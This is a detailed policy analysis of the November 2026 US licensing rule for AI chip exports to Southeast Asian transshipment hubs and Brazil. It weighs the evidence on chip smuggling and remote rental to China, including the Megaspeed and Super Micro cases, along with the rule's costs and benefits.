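# US licensing of AI chips for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and other transshipment hubs

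## What the US licence rules require of a chip buyer in Southeast Asia

The United States controls exports of advanced AI chips, which companies use to train and run large AI models, and withholds the best of them from China. Investigators think chips have still reached China through transshipment hubs, which are third countries that goods pass through on their way elsewhere. The policy question is whether Washington should require a licence for all exports of advanced chips to these hubs, regardless of the buyer. For now, it does. Since 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, has required a licence to export these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The requirement excludes buyers headquartered in the United States.

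An export licence is government permission for a particular transaction. The seller normally applies to BIS, and the chips stay where they are until BIS decides. A licence requirement can apply to an export from the United States, a re-export from one foreign country to another, or a transfer between two parties within a foreign country. A server built in Taiwan and bound for Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore, may never enter the United States. US law still reaches it because the law treats chips made abroad with American technology as American for this purpose. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the new rule keeps this reach worldwide.

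The controls on China date from October 2022. BIS justifies them in the text of the new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), on the grounds that large amounts of computing power can train and run models that support military and intelligence work. The uses it fears include weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. The rule calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, throughout, as an executive order requires, but the chips it covers are the ones usually called AI chips.

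### Destination, buyer and use

A sale can require a licence because of where the chips are going, who is buying them, or what the buyer will do with them. Any one of these reasons is enough, and people who argue about "the licensing rule" are often talking about different requirements.

A country licence requirement depends on where the chips are shipped. If Malaysia is on the list, a shipment there needs a licence even when the buyer is a Malaysian bank with no foreign customers, unless an exclusion applies.

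The headquarters rule covers any firm whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The regulations call the embargoed countries Country Group D:5. There are more than twenty, and for export purposes China includes Hong Kong. The rule applies to such a firm's subsidiaries wherever they are, whether in Kuala Lumpur or Frankfurt.

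The end-use control depends on what the chips will be used for, in this case remote rental, where a customer in one country uses chips in another over a network. Even a data centre owned entirely by Malaysians falls under this control if it rents enough computing power to Chinese companies.

In practice, the rules differ in how much the exporter has to find out. Under the headquarters rule, the exporter must trace who owns the buyer, and a buyer with something to hide will use a clean company as a front. The end-use control applies when the exporter has "knowledge" of the intended rental, which in US export law includes awareness of a high probability as well as certainty. A country licence requires no such investigation, because an exporter shipping chips to Thailand already knows the destination, and BIS can review the transaction before anything ships. This makes it attractive as a tool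 against diversion, the physical movement of chips to an unauthorised user or country, but also means that it affects many buyers who have done nothing wrong.

### From the 2023 headquarters rule to November 2026

The headquarters rule came first, on 17 November 2023. BIS deliberately left remote rental outside the controls. It had concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that supplying computing capacity over a network was not an export, and it took the same view in 2014, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese companies could therefore lawfully rent chips in Johor that they could not buy.

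In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended chip licensing to the whole world and sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen allies, including Japan and Taiwan, were in the top tier and would have faced few limits. Countries under US arms embargoes were in the bottom tier. Most other countries, including Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, were in the middle tier, and the rule would have capped the computing power each could import. In May 2025, amid protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

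BIS did not immediately replace the Diffusion Rule. In July 2025 Bloomberg reported a Commerce Department draft that would have required licences only for Malaysia and Thailand, but it never took effect. The Diffusion Rule had also moved the headquarters requirement for the most powerful class of chips from its own section of the regulations into the new worldwide licence requirement. Once BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, exporters could ask whether the older headquarters requirement had lapsed too.

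BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, states that chips for a Chinese-owned firm need a licence wherever the firm is located. It says this requirement dates from 2023, before the Diffusion Rule, and had applied all along. The bureau added that bona fide data centre operators need not switch off chips they already had, "until further notice". Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that Chinese firms might have bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences while the position was unclear, and that Trump administration officials disputed that there had been any gap in the requirement. On BIS's reading, such sales were violations from the start, though an exporter who had read the May 2025 announcement differently could at least have argued otherwise.

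Washington also eased some export controls over these months. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved applications to sell certain chips to China itself from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

The rule now in force appeared for public inspection on 16 November 2026, days after a scandal at Nvidia over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of passing chips to China. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had ordered and drafted the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never before seen a BIS rule written by anyone other than BIS. The rule is "interim final", so it takes effect immediately and the public comments afterwards. *Commerce moves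 to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to do this.

### What the November 2026 rule contains

BIS gives diversion as its reason for including the five countries. The rule's summary says they present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and a later passage calls the risk "unacceptable". The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The new rule also restores the licence requirement for destinations that had one before the Diffusion Rule, including the Gulf states and much of Central Asia.

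The exclusion covers chips destined for a company that is headquartered in the United States or whose ultimate parent is. It requires reports, which are monthly according to Stan. Morrison Foerster reads the rule as placing this duty on whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the chips. The exclusion does not cover companies from any other country, so a Japanese or German cloud company building in Singapore needs a licence just as a Singaporean one does.

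Chips now need a licence anywhere in the world if the exporter knows they will go into a data centre that remotely provides more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP) to companies headquartered in China, Macau or the other embargoed countries, or to their subsidiaries. TPP is the regulators' measure of a chip's computing power, calculated as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers the chip works on. Spreading the chips over several buildings does not keep an operator under the threshold if they are networked to work as a unified whole, because BIS adds such "linked data centers" together. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

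The control also applies after delivery. If a data centre imports the chips for local customers and turns to Chinese ones a year later, that change of use needs a licence. The owner or operator has to get it, even if they had no part in the original sale. The control also covers chips inside a foreign-made server. Many US controls exempt foreign products in which American parts make up only a small share, but this one applies however small the share is.

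BIS exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that picks the next video or product for a user, from the rental control because it says they do not pose the same threat. The exemption does not allow a Chinese video company to buy the chips, and the Malaysian company that rents chips to it still needs the country licence.

BIS will review rental applications case by case. The outline of changes at the start of the rule gives that standard only for the rental control. Its entry for the five countries mentions the licence requirement and the diversion risk but gives no standard of review. The standard matters to a Malaysian buyer about as much as the requirement itself, because the licence could amount to anything from a delay, under a presumption of approval, to a ban, under a presumption of denial.

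Data centres that were already renting above the threshold to such companies before publication have 90 days to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions", a serious threat to an operator that needs new chips every couple of years. The rule's text gives the 90 days to existing data centres, although Johnson describes it as time for companies with pending chip sales. Goods in transit get a separate, conditional 30 days. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of work by the research firm of that name, gives the deadlines as 17 February 2027 for the data centres and 21 December 2026 for the shipments. Comments on the rule close on 19 January 2027, only four weeks before the data centres' deadline. Morrison Foerster calls several of BIS's assertions about the legal status of past rentals "contestable".

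Governments in the region face pressure too. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It is prepared to consider consequences including import restrictions, a lower standing in the export control system and additions to the Entity List, the US list of named firms to which exports need a licence, which is often refused. The rule also makes it harder for chip designers in countries under a licence requirement to have advanced chips made without US scrutiny. It formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS stopped enforcing eighteen months earlier.

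### An order of 1,000 H100s

The threshold of 12,000,000 TPP is equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100s, a standard data centre chip since 2022. The H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers at its rated peak, and multiplying 989 by 16 gives a TPP of roughly 15,800 per chip. The Chinese business site Huxiu rounds the number of chips to 750 in *中国AI大迁徙* (2026). Nvidia's later B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so some 330 of them reach the threshold.

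An order of 1,000 H100s comes to 15.8 million TPP, well over the threshold. The table shows which triggers apply to five possible buyers, assuming each uses or rents out the whole order as described.

| Buyer and use | Country licence | Headquarters rule | End-use control |
|---|---|---|---|
| US cloud firm in Johor, no Chinese customers | Excluded, with reporting | No | No |
| Malaysian firm, local customers | Yes | No | No |
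| Malaysian firm, renting to a Chinese company | Yes | No | Yes |
| Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese firm, own use | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Japanese data centre in Japan, renting to a Chinese company | No | No | Yes |

The American firm has the easiest time, but its exclusion removes only the country licence requirement. If it rented all 1,000 chips to a Chinese AI company, the end-use control would apply to it as it would to anyone else.

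The Malaysian firm with local customers is the buyer whose position changed most on 19 November. It has no Chinese owner or tenant, and it needed no US licence before that date. Now it needs one for even a single chip, because the country licence has no threshold like the one for rentals. If it later wants to send the chips abroad, it also needs a permit from the Malaysian government. The firm may first have trouble finding a supplier, however. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites a report by the Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia has told the firms that build its AI servers to stop sending them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. It adds that the server makers Dell and Supermicro have reportedly told customers there that they cannot ship machines already on order.

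When the same firm rents to a Chinese company, the requirements also depend on the size of the contract. At 700 chips, or about 11 million TPP, the end-use control does not apply and only the country licence is required, though the applicant would normally tell BIS about the planned use anyway. If the firm adds 100 chips in a linked data centre in Singapore for the same customer, the total passes 12.6 million TPP and both requirements apply.

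The new rule formally changes little for the Chinese firm's subsidiary. The headquarters rule has covered it since 2023, at any quantity, and BIS maintains that this coverage never lapsed. On a plain reading, the end-use control also applies, because the data centre would be supplying more than 12 million TPP to a company with a Chinese parent.

Whether the Japanese data centre needs a US licence depends only on its tenant. Japan is not among the five countries, so the operator needs no licence if it limits the Chinese company to 700 chips, while a Malaysian competitor with the same 700 chips and the same customer still has to apply for one.

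## Smuggling and remote rental: what the evidence shows

The November 2026 rule targets both remote rental and diversion. Good evidence shows that Chinese firms arranged to rent chips in Southeast Asia on a very large scale, which was generally lawful until November. The evidence of diversion through Southeast Asia is plentiful but weaker. Much of it is untried criminal charges and press reports based on trade records, company documents and unnamed officials. In several cases, investigators can show that servers left their declared route but not where they ended up.

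### The Singapore fraud case

In February 2025 Singapore prosecutors charged three men, Alan Wei Zhaolun, Aaron Woon Guo Jie and Li Ming, with fraud over purchases of servers. The law minister, K Shanmugam, outlined the case on 3 March (Gao and Hawkins, 2025, *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments*). The men had allegedly misled the suppliers about who would use the servers, which then went from Singapore to Malaysia. Shanmugam said the servers "may contain Nvidia chips", and that the police had acted on an anonymous tip, not at another country's request.

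In July 2026, prosecutors brought nine more charges against Wei, the former chief executive of the Aperia group, for a total of eleven, and charged three of the group's companies. Alkhatib (2026), in *Nvidia chips case*, reports the allegation that in 2023 and 2024 Wei, Woon and another defendant, Jenny Lim, conspired to falsely tell Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user. Prosecutors also accuse Wei of laundering money, and allege that more than S$38 million (about US$29 million) of the gains went into a house. His lawyers said in July that he and the companies would contest every charge, and described the deals as commercial transactions spanning several jurisdictions at a time of "regulatory flux". The court set pre-trial conferences for 14 August. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, reports that Wei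 has pleaded not guilty.

The fraud charges depend on what the defendants told the server makers, so prosecutors can win without showing that any chips reached China. Alkhatib names no Chinese recipient in describing the charges. Shanmugam said in March 2025 that investigators did not know for certain whether Malaysia was the final destination, and that Singapore had asked Malaysia and the United States for information. A conviction would show that a buyer could get past the checks of three large server makers with a false statement, but it would not establish who used the servers.

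Press coverage often tied the case to DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose low-cost AI model alarmed US investors in January 2025. Bloomberg had reported that US officials were investigating whether DeepSeek bought restricted chips through third parties in Singapore, and the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, suggested that it had evaded the controls. Shanmugam did not link DeepSeek to the servers. Alkhatib, writing sixteen months later, mentions the company only because the US investigation had drawn attention to Singapore. The allegation that DeepSeek obtained chips through Singapore is still not supported by a documented shipment.

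### Megaspeed's purchases and the missing 50,000 chips

The Megaspeed case is much larger and involves both rental and alleged diversion. The company bought Nvidia servers, installed them in Southeast Asian data centres and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese firms. It categorically denies smuggling any servers to China.

US officials' suspicion that Megaspeed smuggled chips rests largely on a gap between the number it imported and the number Nvidia found. According to Grunewald, who draws on Bloomberg's reporting, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, for at least $4.6 billion. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request and found about 86,000, leaving about 50,000 unaccounted for. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but it did not say how many it found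 there. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that Nvidia "counted every one".

Both the gap and Nvidia's explanation of it are open to doubt. Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, relays Bloomberg's finding that two of the eight data centre operators on Nvidia's list of visits said they had no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia had also told Bloomberg in mid-November 2025 that everything was where it should be, and did not mention the additional warehouses until December. However, Malaysian trade records show at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips arriving in November 2025 alone. If the import total includes them, about a third of the shortfall could be hardware that was still in boxes or at sea when Nvidia's staff were counting.

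Those November imports are puzzling because Nvidia had supposedly stopped supplying Megaspeed by then. In a joint statement, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) confirmed that Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list in June 2025, a month after Commerce asked for its sales records. BIS agents and Singaporean police carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed the same month.

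One possible answer comes from internal Megaspeed records that Reuters described on 1 December 2026. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) lists a July 2025 order, placed after the cut-off, by Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary Speedmatrix for 249 GB300 modules at a total of $804 million. The seller was Aivres, a Californian server maker with ownership links to Inspur, a Chinese company on the Entity List. If each module is a standard rack of 72 chips, the order comes to 17,928 chips at about $44,850 each. The November imports, worth $787 million, work out at about $44,860 per chip. The similar prices suggest that most of the Aivres order arrived that month, and that Megaspeed kept receiving new Nvidia chips through a server maker after Nvidia had stopped selling to it. Reuters could not establish which orders the suppliers filled.

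The best physical evidence comes from Shanghai. The Business Times (2026), in *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang*, reports that Bloomberg found loan filings in which two Chinese firms described Nvidia Blackwell hardware at a data centre with ties to Megaspeed and its former chief executive, Alice Huang. One firm, Shanghai Shuoyao, pledged a GB300 rack, identified by its serial number, as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan. Shipping Blackwell chips to China has always required a US licence. *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026) adds that Bloomberg traced the rack to the server maker Gigabyte, and that Shuoyao calls its ties to Megaspeed "ordinary commercial cooperation". The filings place restricted hardware in China but do not show that it travelled through Malaysia or Singapore.

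According to Grunewald, two people who know Alice Huang told The Information that she helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips, worth at least $7.5 billion, into China through Chinese companies. It is unclear how much of this overlaps with Megaspeed's purchases. Megaspeed says she left the company in August 2025.

BIS added Megaspeed, five related companies and Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, to the Entity List on 23 November 2026. It cited a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved" in diversion but did not assert that any diversion had occurred, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). Listing a company for such a risk needs less proof than a prosecution. The Justice Department's criminal investigation was still open in mid-November, and its joint statement with Commerce referred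 only to criminal conduct "that may have occurred". Alibaba told Liang (2026), in *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*, that the listing was "erroneous" because Apex had never diverted restricted chips, and that it would "seek all legal avenues" to defend itself.

Jensen Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he wrote, "I did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China," and added that Nvidia was still investigating. According to The News International's *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says* (2026), he told the committee that Nvidia's general counsel stopped the sales after Megaspeed resisted attempts to inspect some units, and that part of the equipment was still boxed. He could not immediately say whether Nvidia had told Commerce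 of its concerns at the time. Boxed equipment would help explain why the auditors' count fell short, but a customer that no longer had the equipment would also be expected to resist inspection.

### Super Micro and OBON

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with smuggling AI servers to China. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, summarises the indictment. Company insiders allegedly sold $2.5 billion of servers to a pass-through company in 2024 and 2025, and brokers allegedly sent most of them on to China. Prosecutors explicitly say that $510 million of the servers reached China, all in April and May 2025. Epoch AI infers from other passages in the indictment that prosecutors believe at least half of the $2.5 billion of servers ended up there.

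Grunewald identifies a Bangkok firm called OBON as the reported recipient of at least about $2.5 billion of servers. He adds that servers worth that much would need over 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred. Prosecutors, whose charges are still unproven, similarly say the pass-through company had nowhere to store or use what it was buying. This lack of capacity is better evidence of onward shipment than a gap in an inventory, because it does not depend on an accurate count.

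### Rented chips in Malaysian data centres

Megaspeed had data centre space for its chips. The records Reuters reviewed include a May 2025 agreement worth $897 million with YTL DC South for 96 megawatts of Malaysian data centre capacity over seven years. Megaspeed was also discussing another 100 megawatts with Computility Technology, and had smaller leases with three other operators. By Grunewald's rule of thumb, the YTL site alone could power servers worth more than $2 billion. A company that only wanted to pass servers on to China would hardly need that capacity. The leases do not account for every chip, but they suggest that Megaspeed's rental business was real and large.

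One customer, Apex, appears repeatedly in the records. In March 2025, Megaspeed recorded refundable deposits from Apex of $2.12 billion for 615 computing modules and $1.52 billion for 440 Blackwell systems, both under a supply agreement that runs to March 2028. A supplementary agreement worth $1.1 billion added 44,820 petaflops of capacity, for delivery by the end of February 2026. That addition alone is about sixty times the threshold in BIS's new rental control if the figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, and about fifteen times if it refers to 4-bit arithmetic, the least demanding format in common use.

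The 110 entries in these records total $13.3 billion, but they include deposits, amendments, loans and overlapping transactions, so the total does not measure revenue or the amount of hardware. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), which gives the total in Singapore dollars, includes Reuters' caution that the documents do not identify the end users, establish that Chinese firms logged in remotely, or show hardware reaching China. Reuters had reported earlier that Apex paid about $4.2 billion in advance to Megaspeed and other companies for computing capacity in Southeast Asia. Alibaba was evidently buying large amounts of computing power there, but it is not known who used it or what they ran on it.

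It is also unclear whether all of this was really rental. According to corporate records that Liang describes, Speedmatrix pledged IT equipment to Apex in June 2024 as security for its contractual obligations. Grunewald remarks that Alibaba's loans and collateral make it look almost as if Alibaba owned the chips. If investigators concluded that Megaspeed had bought the chips on Alibaba's behalf, the 2023 headquarters rule could have required a licence from the start, even though the servers never left Malaysia.

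Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, shows why smuggling and remote rental need to be treated separately. The Business Times reports that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to twelve or more if it loses all overseas computing, which indicates how much renting abroad matters to one leading developer. According to Chinese financing filings cited by Grunewald, Moonshot also rents banned Nvidia servers inside China. The company renting them out reportedly distributes drones and acquired the servers from an online liquor retailer's subsidiary. Moonshot disputes the filings. If they are accurate, the servers are evidence of diversion even though Moonshot rents them, because someone had to bring them into the country.

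### How large the totals might be

Three estimates dominate the debate, and they measure different things. In the earliest, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) puts the median at about 6 percent of the computing power China had for running models and 10 percent of what it had for training them. The researchers mainly multiplied the number of Chinese vendors by the number of chips each sells in a year. The range is so wide because both inputs are uncertain.

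Epoch AI kept that calculation as its resale estimate and added a second estimate based on diversion. Smugglers must divert a chip from its legitimate route before passing it to a user in China, so counts of diverted and resold chips should roughly agree. For the diversion count, Epoch AI added up public allegations from 2024 and 2025, which totaled about 282,000 H100-equivalents, a unit that expresses different chips as multiples of one H100. It then adjusted the total down for false or exaggerated reports and up for undetected cases, with a median assumption that a quarter of diversion is detected. This gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, compared with 700,000 from the resale estimate. Combining the two gives a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of China's total computing power, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

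The two ends are not fully independent, because some of the same chips and news stories appear in both. The detection rate comes partly from studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. Two cases, Super Micro (141,000 H100-equivalents) and Megaspeed (111,000), make up nearly nine-tenths of the documented total. The Megaspeed figure represents the disputed 50,000 chips. If Nvidia did find them all, the documented total drops to about 171,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's full estimate would fall by less, because its model already includes the possibility that none of those chips went missing.

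Even the low end of Epoch AI's interval for smuggled computing power is close to a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself. Smuggling could be trivial only if the Super Micro indictment were badly wrong and the resale market were much smaller than reporters found, which is possible but not the most likely reading of the evidence.

Grunewald's broader estimate, from November 2026, is that smuggled and remotely rented chips together make up "almost half" of China's AI computing power. Subtracting Epoch AI's estimate of one third from his does not reliably give the rental share, because the two estimates have different dates and may be shares of different totals.

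| Estimate | Period | What it counts | Rental included? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | Smuggled chips, of any controlled type | No | Median 140,000 chips |
| Epoch AI, documented cases | 2024–2025 | Chips allegedly diverted or missing | No | About 282,000 H100-equivalents |
| Epoch AI, full estimate | Through 2025 | All smuggled computing power, detected or not | No | Median 660,000 H100-equivalents |
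| Grunewald | November 2026 | Smuggled and rented computing power | Yes | Almost half of China's total |

None of these figures isolates Southeast Asia's share, but Epoch AI's list of cases allows a rough estimate. Super Micro, Megaspeed and the two entries that correspond to the Singapore fraud case make up about 268,000 of the 282,000 documented H100-equivalents, or 95 percent. That is a share of what prosecutors and journalists have alleged, and they may have looked hardest in Southeast Asia. It also includes about 15,600 chips from the Singapore case, whose final destination the authorities had not established. Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand each figure in a major case, while Indonesia appears only through Megaspeed's projects there and Brazil is in none of the cases described here.

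Singapore's share of Nvidia's sales is a poor measure of smuggling, though some commentators have used it as one. A senior Singaporean official said in February 2025 that Nvidia billed more than a fifth of its sales to buyers in Singapore, while chips shipped there accounted for less than 1 percent of its revenue. Gao and Hawkins report both figures. The gap between them does not by itself show that chips are missing, because a multinational can buy servers through a Singapore office and have them delivered to a data centre in another country, and the invoice still counts as a Singapore sale. But the small share shipped to Singapore does not rule out smuggling there either. Nvidia's revenue was about $130 billion in the year to January 2025, so a share just under 1 percent would still be more than a billion dollars of hardware, several times the $390 million at which Epoch AI values the servers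 in the fraud case.

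## The argument for licensing by country, and the objections to it

The case for country licences starts from the smuggling, and it does not need the highest estimates. It does need four further claims:

1. A licence requirement would stop much of the flow.
2. The country is a better trigger than the individual buyer.
3. The gain in security exceeds the cost to buyers, sellers and the region.
4. The requirement is consistent with the rest of US policy, including US sales to China itself.

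Someone can accept that smuggling is large and still reject the November 2026 rule, because any of the first three claims can be false even if the other two are true. The fourth claim is different because an inconsistent policy can still do some good.

### What a licence would stop

Until November, an exporter selling to a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent had to judge for itself whether the buyer was honest. A licence requirement moves that decision to BIS. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Grunewald and Fist (2025) argue that US law gives exporters little reason to check buyers carefully. A company faces criminal penalties only if it breaks the rules wilfully. BIS can impose civil penalties without proving knowledge, but it is reportedly reluctant to do so.

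The obvious objection is that a buyer who deceives Dell can also deceive a licensing officer. The false end-user statement alleged in the Singapore fraud case could have gone on a licence application too, and whether BIS would have caught it depends on what else it asked for. In the Thai case, the buyer apparently lacked the data centre capacity for the servers, so an officer who asked to see a lease or a power contract would have had good grounds to refuse. But an application from Megaspeed, based on its large Malaysian lease, would have looked sound even if some of the chips were going to China, as US officials suspect. Review before shipment should therefore work fairly well against pass-through companies with nowhere to put the servers, but rather badly against real operators that buy more than they install.

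Conditions on the licence could help with the second group. Grunewald and Fist suggest that BIS require chip owners outside the United States to prove periodically that their chips are not in China, as a condition of importing them. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), Nvidia has said it will demand location checks from non-US cloud firms but has given no start date. A licence condition would let BIS refuse the next shipment to an owner who failed the check.

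Licensing by country takes staff. As of mid-2025, Grunewald and Fist counted six BIS export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia. The bureau reportedly had two in-house Mandarin speakers in May 2024. Grunewald and Fist also estimate that smugglers' profits from three reported cases were more than double what BIS spends on enforcement in a year. The November rule adds to the workload because the country licence has no minimum quantity. With too few people, BIS can approve applications with little review, which makes the licence a formality, or let them pile up, which delays honest buyers as well as smugglers. The White House had asked Congress for $313 million for the bureau in fiscal 2026, against $191 million at the time, and the case for country licences is much weaker without money on that scale.

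Smugglers can also move to countries the licensing requirement doesn't cover. Grunewald and Fist cite a Nikkei Asia analysis of customs data showing that shipments of US chips from China to Russia rose from $51 million in 2021 to over $570 million in 2022, the year Western governments imposed sanctions. Trade in servers could shift in the same way, since a pass-through company needs little more than an office and a freight forwarder. The Commerce Secretary's power to add countries partly answers this objection, because it is faster than writing a new rule. But officials have to notice the new route first, and by then chips will already have passed through it.

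Nanos and colleagues, analysts at SemiAnalysis, believe that re-exports from the United States are the largest source of the chips reaching China. If those chips go straight to China, a licence requirement for Malaysia would not cover them. If they go first to a buyer in Southeast Asia, as servers in several of the known cases did, the requirement would apply to that first shipment. Some of these re-exports may be lawful, because the US government now licenses certain sales to China.

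One way to tell whether the licences are working would be to track the price and delivery time of smuggled chips in China. Press reports that Grunewald and Fist reviewed suggest that smuggled chips in 2024 cost not much more than chips bought legally in the United States and arrived within weeks, so smuggling was evidently not very difficult. If the November rule is effective, both the price premium and the delivery time should increase. A count of refused licences would be a poorer measure, since smugglers who expect a refusal will not apply.

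### Why the country and not the company

The Entity List, Washington's existing tool against dishonest buyers, works too slowly. BIS listed Megaspeed seventeen months after its agents had inspected the company, and in that time a Megaspeed subsidiary placed an $804 million order with another seller. Grunewald and Fist report that most of the Chinese chip sellers whom journalists interviewed said they use several distributors and overseas shell companies, and label shipments as tea or toys. A new shell company takes only days to register, but a license requirement tied to the destination country still applies when the buyer's identity is false.

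Licensing by country requires every buyer in the country to apply. Brazil's federal government, for example, plans to spend about R$1 billion on AI computing capacity at a national laboratory, and the machine may need thousands of advanced chips. Queiroz (2026) points out in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil* that Brazil may have to wait for Washington's approval even after it has found the money and chosen a supplier. Nobody has suggested that the laboratory would divert the chips to China. BIS could solve much of this problem, with little risk to security, by presuming approval for public institutions and small orders.

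The choice of countries is harder to defend than the principle of licensing by country. The smuggling cases justify including Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, but the best evidence for including Indonesia is in customs data. China records imports by where they were made, while Taiwan records exports by where they were sent. A Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia is therefore an import from Taiwan in China's figures and an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's. Nanos and colleagues find that China reports 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan reports sending. The category includes ordinary servers that need no licence, but the Indonesian and Malaysian figures imply an average price of $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, which is far too high for ordinary servers and about right for AI servers. The analysts estimate that the trade visible in public statistics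 is worth $11 billion or more in 2026.

That is decent evidence against Indonesia as well as Malaysia, though it can't be used to identify any buyer. The price also jumped in 2026, after BIS had made licensed sales of some AI chips to China possible, so part of the increase could be due to legal trade.

Brazil's listing is harder to explain. Queiroz notes that BIS names no Brazilian company and offers no evidence of diversion there, and calls the listing preventive. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) suggests that the likeliest explanation is a data centre being built at the north-eastern port of Pecém for TikTok, the video app founded by the Chinese company ByteDance. If that is right, the listing has little to do with physical diversion, but it might still close a gap in the rental control. That control exempts recommender systems, and because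 recommending videos is TikTok's main business, a Brazilian operator serving it could qualify. The country licence would let BIS review the chips anyway. This is a guess about BIS's motive, which BIS could settle by giving its reasons.

The omissions are also odd. India is not among the five, although Bloomberg reported that nearly 9,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, had gone through an Indian pharmaceutical company to Russia, which is also under a US arms embargo. Grunewald and Fist cite this case themselves. Nanos and colleagues observe that Chinese companies can still lawfully build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. A published test for adding and removing countries, such as a minimum value of suspected diversion or a record of unanswered requests for information, would answer most of these objections, and listed governments would know what they need to do to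 be removed.

### What the licences cost, and who pays

American and Chinese technology companies have pledged billions of dollars in data centre investment in Southeast Asia. *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026) describes the region's willingness to do business with both countries as part of its appeal. Since the rule came out, SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Banks have paused loans for some projects, and operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips. *Nvidia pauses server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) reports that one executive told the Financial Times there was no guidance on how to apply for a licence.

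It is unclear how much of this the country licence caused, because the rental control took effect on the same day. A supporter of the rule would also count the loss of Chinese tenants as its purpose, not its cost. Those tenants were a large part of the business. Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary reportedly prepaid $4.2 billion, which is equal to a third of SemiAnalysis's total for delays and cancellations. The cost of the country licence itself is the lost business with everyone else. Some of that business has certainly stopped, because Nvidia's reported halt on server shipments covers whole countries and not just operators with Chinese customers. But a halt is to be expected in the first weeks of a rule with no published procedure, so the figures for December 2026 may be a poor guide to the cost a year later.

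The benefit of licensing would be a reduction in China's computing power. If smuggled chips make up a third of that power, as Epoch AI estimates, halving the stock of them would reduce the total by about a sixth. But licences affect only new chips, so a cut of that size would take years, and Chinese companies would make up part of the loss with domestic chips. The benefit is therefore modest, and it depends heavily on the licences stopping about half the flow of smuggled chips.

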